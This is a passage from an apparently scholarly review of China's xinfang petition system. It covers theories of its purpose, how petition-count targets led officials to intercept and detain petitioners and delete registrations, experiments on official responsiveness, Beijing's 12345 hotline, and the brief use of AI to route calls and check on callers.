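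Petitions also give Beijing a filtered view. Li and colleagues cite Dimitrov's calculation that for every complaint to a central body in China there were 17 to lower levels, compared with five in the Soviet Union and three in Bulgaria. The central leadership therefore depends heavily on what local offices pass on, and those offices answer to the leaders whom petitioners complain about. Li and colleagues also found that local authorities bribed staff at the national bureau to delete registrations from its records.

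Xu goes furthest in treating xinfang as a way for the state to gather information. His master's thesis draws on about 20 weeks of fieldwork in one unnamed province between 2014 and 2017, during which he observed work inside the provincial government, read internal files and interviewed officials and student interns. His claim departs from the usual view of xinfang as a way to resolve conflicts, and it remains disputed.

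Xu's new evidence supports only part of the claim. He found a growing number of "information seekers", who contact the government to ask about a policy or to see what officials are like, without wanting anyone to intervene. This shows that conflict resolution is too narrow a description. But in these exchanges the information flows to the citizen, so they provide little evidence of what the state learns. Stronger support comes from his observation elsewhere in the thesis that provincial offices competed to supply their leaders with information, and that the best-informed office gained more freedom to shape policy. That reward gives an office a reason to attract complaints, but it gives the office a reason to settle them only if people would otherwise stop writing.

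### Court, safety valve or lever

Other scholars start from the petitioner. Minzner's 2006 article called xinfang an alternative to the formal judicial system, and An and colleagues write that it parallels the courts and sometimes replaces them. An official survey cited by Human Rights Watch found that 40% of complaints concerned the police, courts and prosecutors. Liu Guoqian (刘国乾, 2014), in *行政信访处理纠纷的预设模式检讨*, cites a 2005 survey of 28 provinces in which people took 49% of disputes to Party and government channels, a category broader than xinfang, and only 22.6% to courts or formal reconsideration.

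Unlike a court, a xinfang office can only forward a petition and press for an answer, although An and colleagues write of xinfang "judgements" that the government has the power to enforce. Human Rights Watch complained that the offices had no published criteria and no independent body to check their decisions.

Liu adds that many petitions concern how officials share out benefits, or whether they have carried out a general policy, and no specific rule settles such questions. The 2005 regulations nevertheless told officials to decide petitions by applying rules to facts, much as a judge would. Officials can therefore turn a petitioner away because no rule covers her complaint, and better procedure would not help her much.

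Human Rights Watch describes petitioning as a "pressure release valve" for a political system with few other outlets. Petitioning is supposed to alert senior officials to corruption and other trouble before discontent spreads. This reading explains why a government might keep a channel that satisfies few of its users, but the events of 2003–06 count against it, because frustrated petitioners turned to disruptive tactics and the authorities responded with force. Feng (冯仕政, 2012), in *国家政权建设与新中国信访制度的形成及演变*, argues that this problem is inherent in the system, which is designed to calm conflicts and cannot satisfy people who want a say in politics, yet helps them to mobilise.

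The political scientist Xi Chen argues that petitioners gain by making trouble. In his study of 644 cases, as reported by Li and colleagues, petitioners who went to high levels were 13.8 times as likely as others to obtain a "procedurally effective response". That is a very large difference, even if people with stronger cases or better organisation were also more likely to go to high levels. But such a response only means that the authorities handled the petition properly, and it need not include the money or land petitioners wanted. Yu's survey is consistent with Chen's argument, as 88% of petitioners wanted to put pressure on their local government and 91% wanted to let the central government know about the situation. Ordinary people were using the system's information function against local officials, since a report to Beijing could hurt a county leader.

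Thireau and Hua call xinfang a "mediating space between state and society" and focus more on the arguments people make there than on who wins. A petitioner accepts the state's authority by writing to it, then holds officials to moral standards that both are supposed to share. In their view, citizens have taken this well beyond what the authorities intended, moving from lamenting their situation to judging public decisions. Zhang would object that this makes petitioners sound too political, because the great majority of petitions against officials concern a specific act that the petitioners want put right.

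Most of these readings are compatible. Leaders can keep xinfang to gather information while a villager treats it as a court and her neighbours use it to embarrass county officials. The information reading explains well why leaders fund the offices, but it is a poor explanation of why people bring petitions to them.

### The 2004 quarrel over abolition

Yu's findings started a public argument while the State Council was revising its petition regulations. He grouped the participants by what they wanted to do with the system.

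Kang Xiaoguang of Tsinghua University and the head of the national bureau's research office wanted to give the petition offices more power. Kang said China had no independent courts to take over the offices' work, and that local officials would behave even worse without petitions. But he was at least as harsh as Yu about the existing system. In one of the press reports in *The Chinese Petitioning System*, he called it a scam in which officials collected intelligence for their superiors and had no intention of helping. He said people sold their belongings to reach Beijing, and if officials did not mean to help them, "at least they should tell them".

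Critics such as the writer Huang Zhong wanted to abolish xinfang because it let the executive intrude on the legislature and the courts. Beijing Review's *Judicial independence should come first* (2005) reported that He Weifang, a law professor at Peking University, put judicial independence first and thought petitions did more harm than good in legal disputes.

Yu proposed keeping petitioning as a form of political participation and moving redress to the courts, though newspapers counted him among the abolitionists. In the short term, Beijing would stop ranking local governments by the number of their petitioners. Judicial bodies would then take over the backlog, and in the long run petitions would go to the people's congresses, China's legislatures, whose deputies could question officials and move to dismiss them. Yu also thought that lowering people's expectations of redress would quickly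 reduce the number who travelled to Beijing. Under his plan, xinfang would openly have been a channel for opinion, which would at least have met Kang's demand for honesty.

Ying replied that xinfang could become an important, perhaps irreplaceable, remedy if the state reformed it. Zhao (趙曉力, 2005), in *信訪的制度邏輯*, doubted that abolition would achieve much, because xinfang was part of the wider system of government and the same problems would remain until that system changed. This is the strongest point against Yu's plan, since nearly two-thirds of Yu's own respondents had already tried the courts.

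Xiong (熊易寒, 2005), in *信訪向何處去？*, described the State Council's new regulations of January 2005 as a "third road" that regulated xinfang without strengthening or weakening it. Yu called himself the loser of the debate and complained that the rules restrained the people more than the officials.

### Did redress ever come first?

Most histories of xinfang do not describe drift, in which a promise of help came first and the offices later settled for gathering information. Kang's accusation of a scam implies only that somebody promised help.

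Feng argues that the mass line gave petition work two tasks, mobilising society and resolving conflicts, and that the state leaned towards the first until 1978 and the second afterwards. Ying (應星, 2013) likewise describes the years from June 1951 to January 1979 as a period of mass mobilisation. Neither of Feng's tasks is information gathering, so whether that was an original purpose is open to argument. But Liu calls the transmission of information the most basic function of xinfang, and Yu believes its founders wanted a channel to carry opinion up to leaders. On either account, redress was not the main purpose in the early decades.

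Former soldiers were already writing to ask for jobs and better treatment around 1950, and some early petitioners had their problems settled. Demand for redress grew after 1978. Thireau and Hua write that more than 1,200 complainants entered Beijing each day in January, April and August 1979, many of them seeking redress for past injustices. The 1995 regulations said that petitioners must receive an answer. In the dissertation *中国信访治理的困境及其重构*, Liu Zhengqiang (刘正强, 2014), a former deputy head of a local petition bureau, writes that claims for redress became dominant in the 1990s. By then people were bringing rights claims in very large numbers to offices that had no power to grant them.

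Xinfang began as a channel for listening and mobilising. People came to expect redress from it, partly because of officials' assurances and partly because the courts disappointed them, but it never acquired the means to meet that expectation. "Drift" is therefore the wrong word for the history as a whole. Liu Guoqian notes that laws and official policy did not explicitly state the redress function, although by 2005 there was a consensus that xinfang had one.

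The best case for a real retreat is the period after 2003. The new leadership was fairly accommodating at first. It asked Beijing to subsidise free bus rides for petitioners, and in 2004 it set up a central committee that could put difficult cases under a ministry's supervision and send teams to check on local governments. Then, as Li and colleagues show, it turned to control and suppression, and by late 2008 the wave of petitioning was largely over. The leadership was now doing less for petitioners than it had at first, and it also knew less, because petitioners were intercepted and registrations were deleted.

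Other scholars who think xinfang has gone wrong do not describe a shift towards information either. Lin and Wang (2012), in *正题与反题*, trace three decades of rule-making and find that it exposed a deviation, in which xinfang neither achieved social stability nor protected rights. Chen Baifeng (2016), in *The Alienation of the Letter-and-Visit System and the Transformation of Grassroots Governance*, attributes the change to petitioners, some of whom moved from defending their rights to petitioning for gain.

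The published studies draw on one season of interviews in Beijing and 123 letters from Shenzhen, which is too little to show whether redress became rarer once the state had promised an answer. That would take a yearly record, starting in 1995, of what petitioners asked for and what they received.

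## Why petition offices collect more than they remedy

Petitioners want a decision, but a xinfang office usually cannot give one, so many would go home disappointed even if every official they met were honest. The rules that govern their careers also give local officials reasons to silence petitioners and keep complaints from their superiors.

### Forwarding without deciding

Xinfang offices mostly forward petitions to other bodies. They very rarely persuade a senior official to step in, as Minzner explained in *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010), the record of a roundtable held by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

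A petitioner can therefore visit many offices and get nothing from any of them. Li and colleagues describe four people from Hanyuan county in Sichuan who went to Beijing in September 2004 over compensation for relocation caused by a dam. In nearly two weeks they visited 23 ministries. Only the Ministry of Water Resources responded formally, saying the matter fell outside its jurisdiction. The four went home and started a large protest that eventually turned violent.

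Even a reply from the Supreme Court may be worthless. Sara Davis, who interviewed 34 petitioners for Human Rights Watch in 2005, told the commission's roundtable that only one had obtained a letter from the court in response to his petition. He had more than twenty, but when he asked the head of the court's petition office what use they were, he was told they were no use.

Putting the system online has not given the offices more power. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) quotes a petition official in one of China's largest cities, who said that ordinary people believe the online platform can do anything, but it only receives complaints.

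The 2005 regulations made it harder to move a case away from the officials under complaint. Under the principle of "territorial jurisdiction", petitioners had to find a solution in their home province even if the provincial authorities were the problem. Li Xiaorong, a scholar at the University of Maryland, called this "self-review" at the same roundtable. According to Li and colleagues, petition offices often passed referrals from the national bureau to the officials named in them, and many of those officials retaliated. The rule also failed people whose disputes crossed a provincial border. One man from Hunan accused authorities in Henan of a fraud that had bankrupted him, but he had to register as a petitioner in Hunan, which had no power over Henan.

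Local governments sometimes refused claims that they accepted were fair. A man in Jilin asked a city government to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had been misled into paying for retirement insurance. The city admitted that the demand was not unreasonable and the sum was fairly small, but refused because tens of thousands of other retired workers had been made to buy the same insurance and might also ask for refunds. In Guizhou, a farmer's son died after a beating in custody. A county police chief told the farmer that he could not possibly win, because more than 100 officials would lose their jobs if he did.

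Some cases were hard to settle. The events could be decades old, with the witnesses gone and the records poor. One Henan petitioner said he would not stop petitioning until every official, police officer and judge who had denied him justice was punished, which no county could promise. A local party secretary told the researchers that he could accept the national bureau's estimate that 80% of petitioners were reasonable. His problem was the other 20%, because Beijing had set him a target for them without giving him a policy for handling them.

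### Petition counts and promotion

Chinese officials work under "cadre responsibility systems", in which superiors set them targets for things such as economic growth, birth control and social order. Good results bring bonuses and faster promotion, while bad ones bring fines or a black mark in the personnel file. Superiors commonly measure social order by counting petitions, especially mass petitions. Minzner told the roundtable that local officials in Anhui province received a warning if 50 or more petitioners went together to the provincial capital, or 20 or more to Beijing. Officials were suspended if the group reached 100 in the provincial capital or 30 in Beijing.

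The central authorities added a national ranking to these local rules in late 2004. That September they had opened a holding centre at Majialou, in suburban Beijing, for people the police had caught in "non-normal petitioning", such as kneeling in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm a ministry's gates. Officials from the petitioners' home areas had to collect them and sign a contract promising to make them stop. At first, some officials released the petitioners as soon as they were outside. Then a central committee began issuing monthly circulars ranking the provinces by the number of cases registered at Majialou. Nearly every province ranked its prefectures in the same way, which put pressure on the counties too.

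In 2006 Beijing threatened local leaders with penalties ranging from smaller bonuses to criminal prosecution. Some places gave the target "veto power", meaning that a county leader who missed it could fail the whole appraisal. Li and colleagues found no evidence that anybody failed an appraisal over a single petitioner, but they found that a committee in Hebei had reprimanded six county officials by name for not coming to report on the petitioners assigned to them.

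Settling a case and silencing a petitioner have the same effect on this kind of ranking, because each lowers the count by one. Some officials did settle cases, though they usually tried threats or force first. They often paid modest compensation, which they called poverty relief, on condition that the petitioning stopped for good. One county party secretary in Hebei gathered farmers who had gone to Beijing to complain about embezzlement, had the village secretary read out his resignation, and made him stay silent while the farmers berated him.

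County leaders often found it easier to intercept petitioners, so they sent police and staff to Beijing to catch them before they could register at the national bureau. These "retrievers" sometimes posed as petitioners and picked out people from their own area by accent. They held many petitioners in "black jails", which had no legal status and were often in the basements of the offices that local governments keep in the capital. Retrievers from different provinces paid one another to beat petitioners, so that the victims would not recognise their attackers and sue. Some local governments also watched petitioners' houses around the clock and posted police at railway and bus stations. They sent the most persistent petitioners to "legal education schools", mental hospitals or labour camps.

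Davis thought most black jails were way stations where officials collected and threatened people before sending them home. Even a short stay could be dangerous. Li Xiaorong told the roundtable about Li Shulian, a petitioner from Shandong whom interceptors had brought back from Beijing. Li Shulian died in a local black jail in October 2009, and the police called her death a suicide.

Beijing did not have to order any of this. According to Nicholas Bequelin of Human Rights Watch, quoted by the non-profit news site China Digital Times, the central government's message to local officials was that it did not want their petitioners in the capital, did not want to know how they kept them away, and would not necessarily protect the officials if something went wrong. The site also mentions ten people from Henan who were convicted of illegal imprisonment, but a county leader had to weigh a small risk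 of prosecution against a monthly ranking.

### Why trouble works better than patience

Officials who fear disorder attend first to the petitions that could lead to it. Gui (2017) writes that the state has treated stability as its top priority and, since the 1990s, has pressed its agents to deal with protests promptly. Minzner argues that xinfang mainly serves to bring senior officials into the disputes that could cause unrest, and does not try to resolve all grievances equally under the law.

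Minzner's best example is from 2006, when seventy migrant workers in Yingzhou, Anhui, surrounded the provincial Party headquarters after losing a claim for back wages in the provincial high court. The next day, Party leaders arranged compensation on terms that technically violated the court's decision. Minzner told the roundtable that such victories are rare. But other petitioners hear about them, and can largely infer from the penalty thresholds how many people to bring. Under Anhui's rules, local officials were first penalized, with a warning, when a group going to Beijing reached 20 people.

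Escalation can also lead to punishment and leave the original complaint unresolved. In *Why the Chinese Public Prefer Administrative Petitioning over Litigation* (2009), Zhang recounts the protests against taxes and fees in Ningxiang county, Hunan. Government forces clashed with several thousand demonstrators in January 1999, and one peasant died. The protesters then petitioned in Changsha and Beijing. The dead man's family received 60,000 yuan, nine organisers went to prison for two to six years, and the authorities did nothing about the fees.

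The courts suffer as well. Minzner cited research on courts in southern China that paid petitioners out of their own budgets to get them off the streets, without deciding their cases. People who see this learn that gathering a crowd matters more than winning a judgment, and a lone villager who has a strong claim but doesn't want to cause trouble becomes an even lower priority.

### Ten thousand complaints, two hundred investigations

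Limited staff would keep the rate of redress low even if officials took cases strictly on merit. A hypothetical office might receive 10,000 complaints a year and be able to investigate 200. If redress requires an investigation, at most 2% of complainants can get it. If investigators uphold half of the claims they investigate, 1% do. Doubling the number of investigators would raise the maximum to 4%.

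A petition office can record more complaints than it can remedy, because a clerk needs only minutes to log a complaint's subject and place. Suppose an office logs all 10,000 complaints it receives in a year in its trend table, and 1,200 of them concern unpaid wages, up from 800 the year before. The office can report a 50% rise in wage complaints without investigating any employer.

One decision can sometimes settle many complaints. If one of the 200 investigations ended with an employer being ordered to pay 600 workers who had all complained, the ceiling would rise to almost 8%. A xinfang office cannot give that order. The Jilin insurance case also suggests that officials may resist most when one decision would help the most people, because redress then costs the most.

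Zhang estimates that people lodged perhaps four or five million petitions a year about administrative grievances between 1996 and 2004, compared with about 100,000 administrative complaints in the courts. More investigators would help some of these petitioners, but they would not change what happens to a claim after it is sent back to the government that refused it.

### How the same incentives spoil the information

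If officials in the invented example keep 400 of the wage complaints off the register, the trend table shows 800, the same as the previous year, and the leadership sees no problem. Something similar happened in Beijing.

Local officials who had failed to stop a petitioner could pay to have the registration deleted before it became a permanent record. Richer localities rented rooms inside the national bureau and paid receptionists to send petitioners to those rooms. They also paid police to keep detained petitioners away from Majialou, where each arrival would have counted in the rankings. Beijing police officers said the going rate was 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Hiding a petitioner could cost as much as the refund the man in Jilin wanted, but it set no precedent for anyone else. Two county officials in Henan told subordinates that deleting a registration cost money but avoided the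 political loss of leaving it in place.

Staff at the national bureau could also make the offer. Li Xiaorong told the roundtable that they would register a petitioner, then phone her local government's Beijing office and offer to erase the record if someone came to pay and take her away.

The number of petitions registered at the national bureau fell in late 2006, for the first time since the bureau took its present form in 2000. Part of the fall was real, since police and veteran petitioners estimated that the number of petitioners living in Beijing shrank by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008. But a central leader who read only the register could not tell whether local governments had satisfied the petitioners, locked them up or paid to have their petitions deleted.

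The best measurement of such filtering comes from *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018), which used emails leaked in December 2014 from the Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south-central China. Like petition offices, the department monitored complaints. It watched what people posted online and wrote regular reports on complaints that were causing public anger. It kept some reports inside the prefecture and sent others to provincial leaders, so Pan and Chen could compare what officials knew with what they passed on.

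They focused on 319 reports from January to November 2014, which contained 1,412 complaints after they removed exact duplicates. They coded by hand whether each complaint accused the prefecture or one of its counties of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, violence or illegal land seizure. They also recorded which counties had ties to the prefecture's leaders, counting a county as tied if at least two members of the prefecture's top Party committee had been born or had worked there.

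| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Counties without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those about other matters | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

(The article's text gives 31% for the prefecture government, but 17 out of 78 is 22%.) Officials mostly protected themselves, then their friends, and were more willing than usual to report wrongdoing in counties where they had no ties.

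Pan and Chen found that an accusation against the prefecture lowered the chance of upward reporting by about 21 percentage points, even after allowing for measures of innocent reasons that could explain the omission, such as the complaint being trivial, unreliable, already known to the province or outside the prefecture's responsibilities. Complaints that affected a group were 46 points less likely to be reported upward than those that affected one person or household, and the most negative complaints were 51 points less likely to be reported than the most positive. The province therefore received an especially poor picture of the widely shared, angry grievances that matter most for detecting unrest.

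The reports contained real complaints, so nobody had to falsify anything, and leaving complaints out is harder to punish than reporting a false statistic. But the evidence covers only one prefecture and one channel, and the province may have learned more by phone or through other agencies. Pan and Chen argue that such channels would have made concealment riskier, and that the prefecture was not unusual. In 45 of the 54 prefectures they sampled, leaders were in the same position relative to their provincial superiors and could still win promotion.

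Xinfang offices may filter information either more or less than propaganda departments do, but they share the main weakness, because a prefecture's petition office answers mainly to the prefecture's own leaders.

### After the national rankings

In 2013 the central government stopped its monthly ranking of provinces by petitions. The ranking had made petitions registered in Beijing dangerous to provincial leaders' careers, so ending it removed one strong reason to intercept petitioners or pay to have registrations deleted. Provinces, cities and districts could still set their own targets.

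Hu and colleagues found such targets still in use in a city district of about 1.12 million people. They interviewed 28 petition officials and 22 people who had petitioned online, mainly between 2022 and 2024, and read internal documents. The district appraises officials on how promptly they handle petitions, how many people petition again, how that number changes from year to year, and how satisfied the public is. It rates officials "unqualified" if they mishandle a case and cause a major collective protest.

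Petitioners benefit from this because they can follow each step of a case online and officials process complaints faster. But Hu and colleagues describe much of the work as "mechanical responsiveness", in which officials produce what their superiors want to see and leave the dispute unresolved. Some replies solve the problem, some start a process that may lead nowhere, and others do neither. The newer targets at least reward officials for answering, while the old ranking rewarded them only when petitioners stayed away. But an official who is marked down for repeat petitions can still improve the figure by persuading someone to give up.

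Responsibility for complaints has also moved further down, to neighbourhood officials. *Engagement without Resolution* (Huan He, 2025) draws on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with more than 60 officials in a district of a large eastern city. Neighbourhood officials there must take responsibility for almost any complaint, but district departments keep most enforcement powers and now have less reason to help. The problem is worst in routine cases, because political pressure makes officials cooperate when a dispute looks dangerous. This gives petitioners who notice the difference another reason to make trouble.

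The end of the rankings did not mean that the central government had turned against coercion. Cai and Chen argue that when it puts social control first, as it has under Xi Jinping, it signals that it will tolerate local governments' use of force. None of these studies counts interceptions before and after 2013, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### What other complaint offices could share

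Interception on this scale requires police who obey the officials being complained about, and courts too weak to free the people detained. A black jail would be much harder to run where a relative could bring a lawyer and a journalist to the door. The threat of unrest is also especially powerful in a state that counts a crowd outside a government building against its officials.

The other causes do not depend on one-party rule. A regulator in a democracy can have 10,000 complaints and only 200 investigators. A customer-service team that is allowed to apologise but not to give refunds is in much the same position as a neighbourhood official in China. The Dutch welfare office described earlier sends a complaint about a refused benefit back to the caseworker who refused it.

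Counting complaints can distort behaviour in any country. An organisation close to the UK data protection regulator's planned complaint threshold could stay below it by treating people better or by making its complaints page harder to find. The regulator can guard against the second response only if people can easily reach it directly.

A company that summarises complaints about its own product for a regulator has the same motive as the Chinese prefecture to leave out the worst ones. It helps if the regulator can see the original complaints, but someone also has to read them. Most of the online complaints in Pan and Chen's study stayed on public websites that the prefecture could not censor. Provincial governments could have read them there, but they relied mainly on reports from lower levels of government.

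## Chinese channels that get more answers: hotlines, online mailboxes and public appeals

Chinese officials ignore many complaints and answer others within a day. To find out why, researchers have sent nearly identical messages to large numbers of officials, varying one sentence or the channel. None of these officials was independent of the political system they worked in, so independence cannot explain why some messages got more answers than others.

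### A refused family and a vague threat

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help on the websites of 2,103 county governments. The invented writer said he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, and the residential committee had called him ineligible for Dibao, China's minimum income benefit. He asked the county to help his family get it. His situation was similar to that of the refused applicant in the Dutch example.

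The researchers randomly assigned each county to receive one of four versions. The first contained only the basic request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same problem and "we'll try to figure out what we can do together about this situation". In the third, he added that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, and in the fourth, that he was a longtime, loyal Party member.

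| What the man added | Counties | Any reply | Reply with direct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 166 (32%) | 91 (18%) |
| A hint of joint action | 525 | 221 (42%) | 133 (25%) |
| A threat to tell superiors | 531 | 215 (40%) | 121 (23%) |
| Loyalty to the Party | 528 | 190 (36%) | 93 (18%) |

Both threats worked. The difference between them could be due to chance, and so could the small effect of Party loyalty. Most of the people who commented on the design beforehand thought the hint of joint action was too mild to have any effect.

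That hint also made counties more likely to reply publicly. The threat to tell superiors had no clear effect on public replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is an easy way to reassure a whole group, whereas an official who worries about superiors would rather keep bad news private.

Many of the replies were of little use. Some counties wrote only that the request lacked detail, such as an address, and the threat to tell superiors increased such replies from 33 to 50. A more helpful county explained its income limit and referred the man to the township office. Even that county could not have reversed the refusal, because the family did not exist. The experiment shows that a threat gets more answers, but not whether it would have got a real family any money.

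A 2013 survey that Chen and colleagues cite comes a little closer to measuring outcomes. In 29 provincial capitals, about a tenth of respondents had taken a complaint or suggestion to local government, and 54.8% of those said they had received help resolving their problem. That is far higher than the 0.2% from Yu's survey of petitioners in Beijing. But the 2013 survey covers only large cities and includes people who merely had a suggestion, and "help" can mean much less than redress.

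### Why mayors' offices answer harmless questions

Officials also answer people who make no threats, so fear of trouble can't be the whole explanation. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, tested the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online channel that nearly every Chinese prefecture offers. As in a xinfang office, staff usually pass each letter to the responsible bureau. In 2012 and 2013 the researchers sent 1,225 letters in five rounds, asking about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes and how to start a company.

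They received 532 helpful replies, or 43%, counting those that only said which office to contact. In similar tests, American state legislators and members of Congress answered between 19% and 57% of messages, depending on the question, and Italian local bureaucrats answered 33%. These comparisons are loose, since a Chinese prefecture has far more staff than an American legislator.

Migrant workers and recent graduates did about equally well, at 46% and 45%. A graduate who wants to open a business is not about to march on the town hall, so Distelhorst and Hou looked for another reason to answer him. They build on Dimitrov's argument that a government has to settle some complaints to keep people writing. In simplified form, a citizen writes if

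*p × b > c*

where *p* is the chance, in her view, that the office will solve her problem, *b* is what a solution is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of writing, mostly in time. Each useless answer lowers *p*, and once *p × b* drops below *c* she stops writing. A government therefore gains most from good answers in places where many people need help.

Consistent with this, prefectures with more labour protests and less farming gave more helpful replies. Those with higher revenue per person did no better once the researchers controlled for the other factors. But this part of the study is observational, and protests may simply make officials nervous about everyone who writes.

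The formula also implies that people with more at stake will write even when their chance of success is lower. Suppose the time needed to write a letter is worth 20 yuan. Somebody asking about a 200-yuan subsidy will write only if the chance of success is at least 10%, but a villager who is owed 20,000 yuan will write even if it is one in a thousand. An office that wanted only information could keep both of them writing by answering the easy question about the subsidy and almost never paying the villager. This example is a calculation, not an empirical finding, but it would explain how a 43% reply rate can exist alongside petitioners who persist for years with hardly any success.

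Distelhorst and Hou say their study can't show whether the mailbox gets people services or changes policy. They read 100 real letters that ten prefectures had published. About a third concerned social benefits such as pensions and health insurance, 17% asked officials to step into economic disputes, and 4% alleged corruption. Officials had probably screened out the angriest letters.

### Factories that cleaned up

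The best evidence that complaints can change more than the reply rate comes from pollution control. China's environment ministry continuously monitors 24,620 large industrial plants, and anyone can look up their hourly emissions online. Regulators therefore know which plants break the limits, yet more than a third of the plants did so in 2019. Because regulators already have the emissions data, all they learn from a complaint about such a plant is that someone objects.

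*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide experiment that used this system from May to December 2020. The researchers assigned one-seventh of the plants to a control group, which volunteers did not complain about. For another five-sevenths, volunteers complained privately whenever a plant broke a limit, either to the local environment bureau (by direct message, website or hotline) or by phoning the firm. For the remaining seventh, they posted their complaints publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the bureau. Volunteers made 2,941 complaints in all, with much the same wording throughout.

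On a typical day, 0.94% of the control plants broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also lowered the sulphur dioxide concentration in the plants' emissions by 12%. Which private route the volunteers used made no measurable difference.

The researchers then tested whether visibility mattered by hiring a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. The added likes and shares raised the bureaus' reply rate by about six percentage points, from 15.5%, and increased documented inspections by more than 60%. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that regulators normally favour economic growth, and that public complaints make them worry more about unrest.

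One result seems to contradict the county experiment. In half of the private Weibo messages, the volunteers threatened to go to a higher level of government, and this had no detectable effect. Buntaine and colleagues point out that every level of government can already see complaints made through the ministry's own platform. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the threats were made in direct messages outside that platform, but higher officials could see the emissions data anyway. A county's refusal to pay a poor family is much harder for them to see, so the threat probably works only when superiors don't already know about the problem.

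Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints simply moved inspectors from one factory to another, which would have made plants without complaints dirtier. They opened 95% of plants to complaints in some prefectures and 70% in others. The control plants, which were closed to complaints, broke pollution limits about equally often in both groups. The researchers infer that enforcement had been weak because of a lack of public pressure, not a lack of staff or other capacity.

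They may well be right about pollution, but the remedy was unusually easy. Almost all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already owned the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Inspectors can also use a meter to check whether a plant has broken a limit, but no meter can show whether officials measured a villager's woodland correctly ten years ago. Paying her would also cost the government money.

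The volunteers also asked for nothing for themselves. People living near the plants may have benefited from cleaner air, but nobody in the experiment claimed compensation for damaged lungs or crops.

### A hotline that grades officials

Most Chinese cities now have a 12345 hotline, a single number for questions and complaints about local services. In 2019 Beijing built a scheme around its hotline, called "Swift Response to Public Complaints" in English. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reports that the hotline handled 180 million requests in seven years.

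An operator either answers the caller directly or writes a work order and sends it to the body responsible. Of the 25.8 million requests to Beijing's 12345 hotline in 2025, operators answered 63.6% themselves and sent on the other 9.4 million (北京市政务服务和数据管理局, *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告*, 2026). Chaoyang received nearly 1.4 million of these, the most of any district.

National guidance from the general office of China's cabinet (国务院办公厅, 2025) tells hotlines to keep an up-to-date catalogue of which body handles what. If the catalogue does not settle a case, the hotline's managers should get the bodies concerned to agree on which will lead, and can ask the offices in charge of staffing or legal affairs to define responsibilities. Hotlines must not hand a department's work to neighbourhood officials, which is the problem that He found in an eastern city.

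Hotline operators do not take cases that belong in court or another formal procedure, or that are already in xinfang. They only tell the caller which route to use, and the villager with the old land claim could easily get nothing more than that. The problems hotlines handle are therefore easier on average than those petition offices handle.

According to the Beijing Municipal Government (2026), the city grades its districts and departments on how often they respond to callers, resolve their problems and satisfy them. The city has also publicly ranked 333 lower-level governments, with an honour list for the best and a shame list for the worst. To score well, a district needs its callers to say that it helped them, which is a much better incentive than the old petition rankings gave.

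On the official figures, the improvement has been enormous. Beijing Forum on SRPC's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024) quotes the head of the city's hotline authority, who said that resolution had risen from 53% to 97% in six years and satisfaction from 65% to 97.3%. For 2025 the city reports 97.3% and 97.7%. (CGTN applies the 97.3% resolution rate to all seven years, which can't be right if the scheme began at 53%.)

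Simple questions explain little of the high resolution rate. The city's report does not define which requests the rate covers. In the worst case, it covers all 25.8 million, and the roughly 700,000 that went unresolved were all among the 9.4 million that operators sent on. Even then, nearly 93% of the requests sent on would have been resolved. A generous definition of "resolved" could explain much more of the high rate.

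The number of cases sent on also fell by 15.3% in 2025, but some of the fall may be due to a change in counting. According to a footnote, the city stopped counting cases that certain companies handle through a fast-track arrangement.

### How officials game the scores

A department can raise its completion rate by fixing problems, but also by closing cases it has not fixed or by returning difficult ones, claiming that someone else is responsible.

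The evidence that officials do this comes mostly from orders to stop. In 2025 国务院办公厅, the State Council's general office, warned hotlines against unrealistic targets and pursuing rankings at the expense of other goals. In Haikou, the capital of Hainan province, a hotline official told 中国城市报, a newspaper about urban affairs, that this year's campaign was aimed at departments that chase completion rates and return cases without good reason. The same newspaper reported that Zhangye, in the north-west, has promised to stop officials from closing cases falsely, perfunctorily or only on paper. These campaigns suggest that false closures happen, but none of the cities has published a count of them.

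Haikou has some sensible protections. Two people must check a department's request to return a case, and complaints have a limit of seven working days. Callers' own judgments can also escalate a case. If a caller says twice that the problem remains unsolved or the answer is unsatisfactory, the system automatically sends the department a reminder, and after four such reports it starts formal supervision. If that fails too, the hotline can take the case to a media programme called "Live 12345". Publicity also worked best against the factories.

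A riskier proposal is to grade officials on whether repeat complaints fall. A 2026 article in 中国城市报 criticised some cities for leaving out such measures and grading officials on single cases, without checking whether the same problem is becoming rarer. Prevention is a good aim, but officials who gain from fewer complaints have a reason to discourage callers, as they did under the petition rankings. It would be safer to measure the problem itself, for example by counting potholes instead of complaints about them.

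### What AI does with the calls

Cities have begun to use AI at almost every stage of a call. The hotline in Luoyang, Henan, trained its models on millions of past work orders. An official there told 中国城市报 in 2026 that the models extract the main points of a complaint and match it to a department. The combined accuracy of these assignments and the replies the system suggests to operators is above 80% after human review.

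Better sorting can help the caller, because a complaint that reaches the right department on the first day is less likely to be passed between offices. But at an accuracy just above 80%, nearly one suggestion in five would be wrong, and the complaints that are hardest to assign are often the ones departments already try to return.

In Beijing, AI drafts work orders and shows hotline operators possible answers during a call. In 2024 the city piloted a robot that phones callers afterwards to ask whether anyone responded, whether the problem was resolved and whether they were satisfied, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). The city grades its officials on the rates of response, resolution and satisfaction. The robot can reach many more callers than human staff, which should make these scores harder to manipulate. The follow-up call does little for a dissatisfied caller unless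 somebody then reopens the case.

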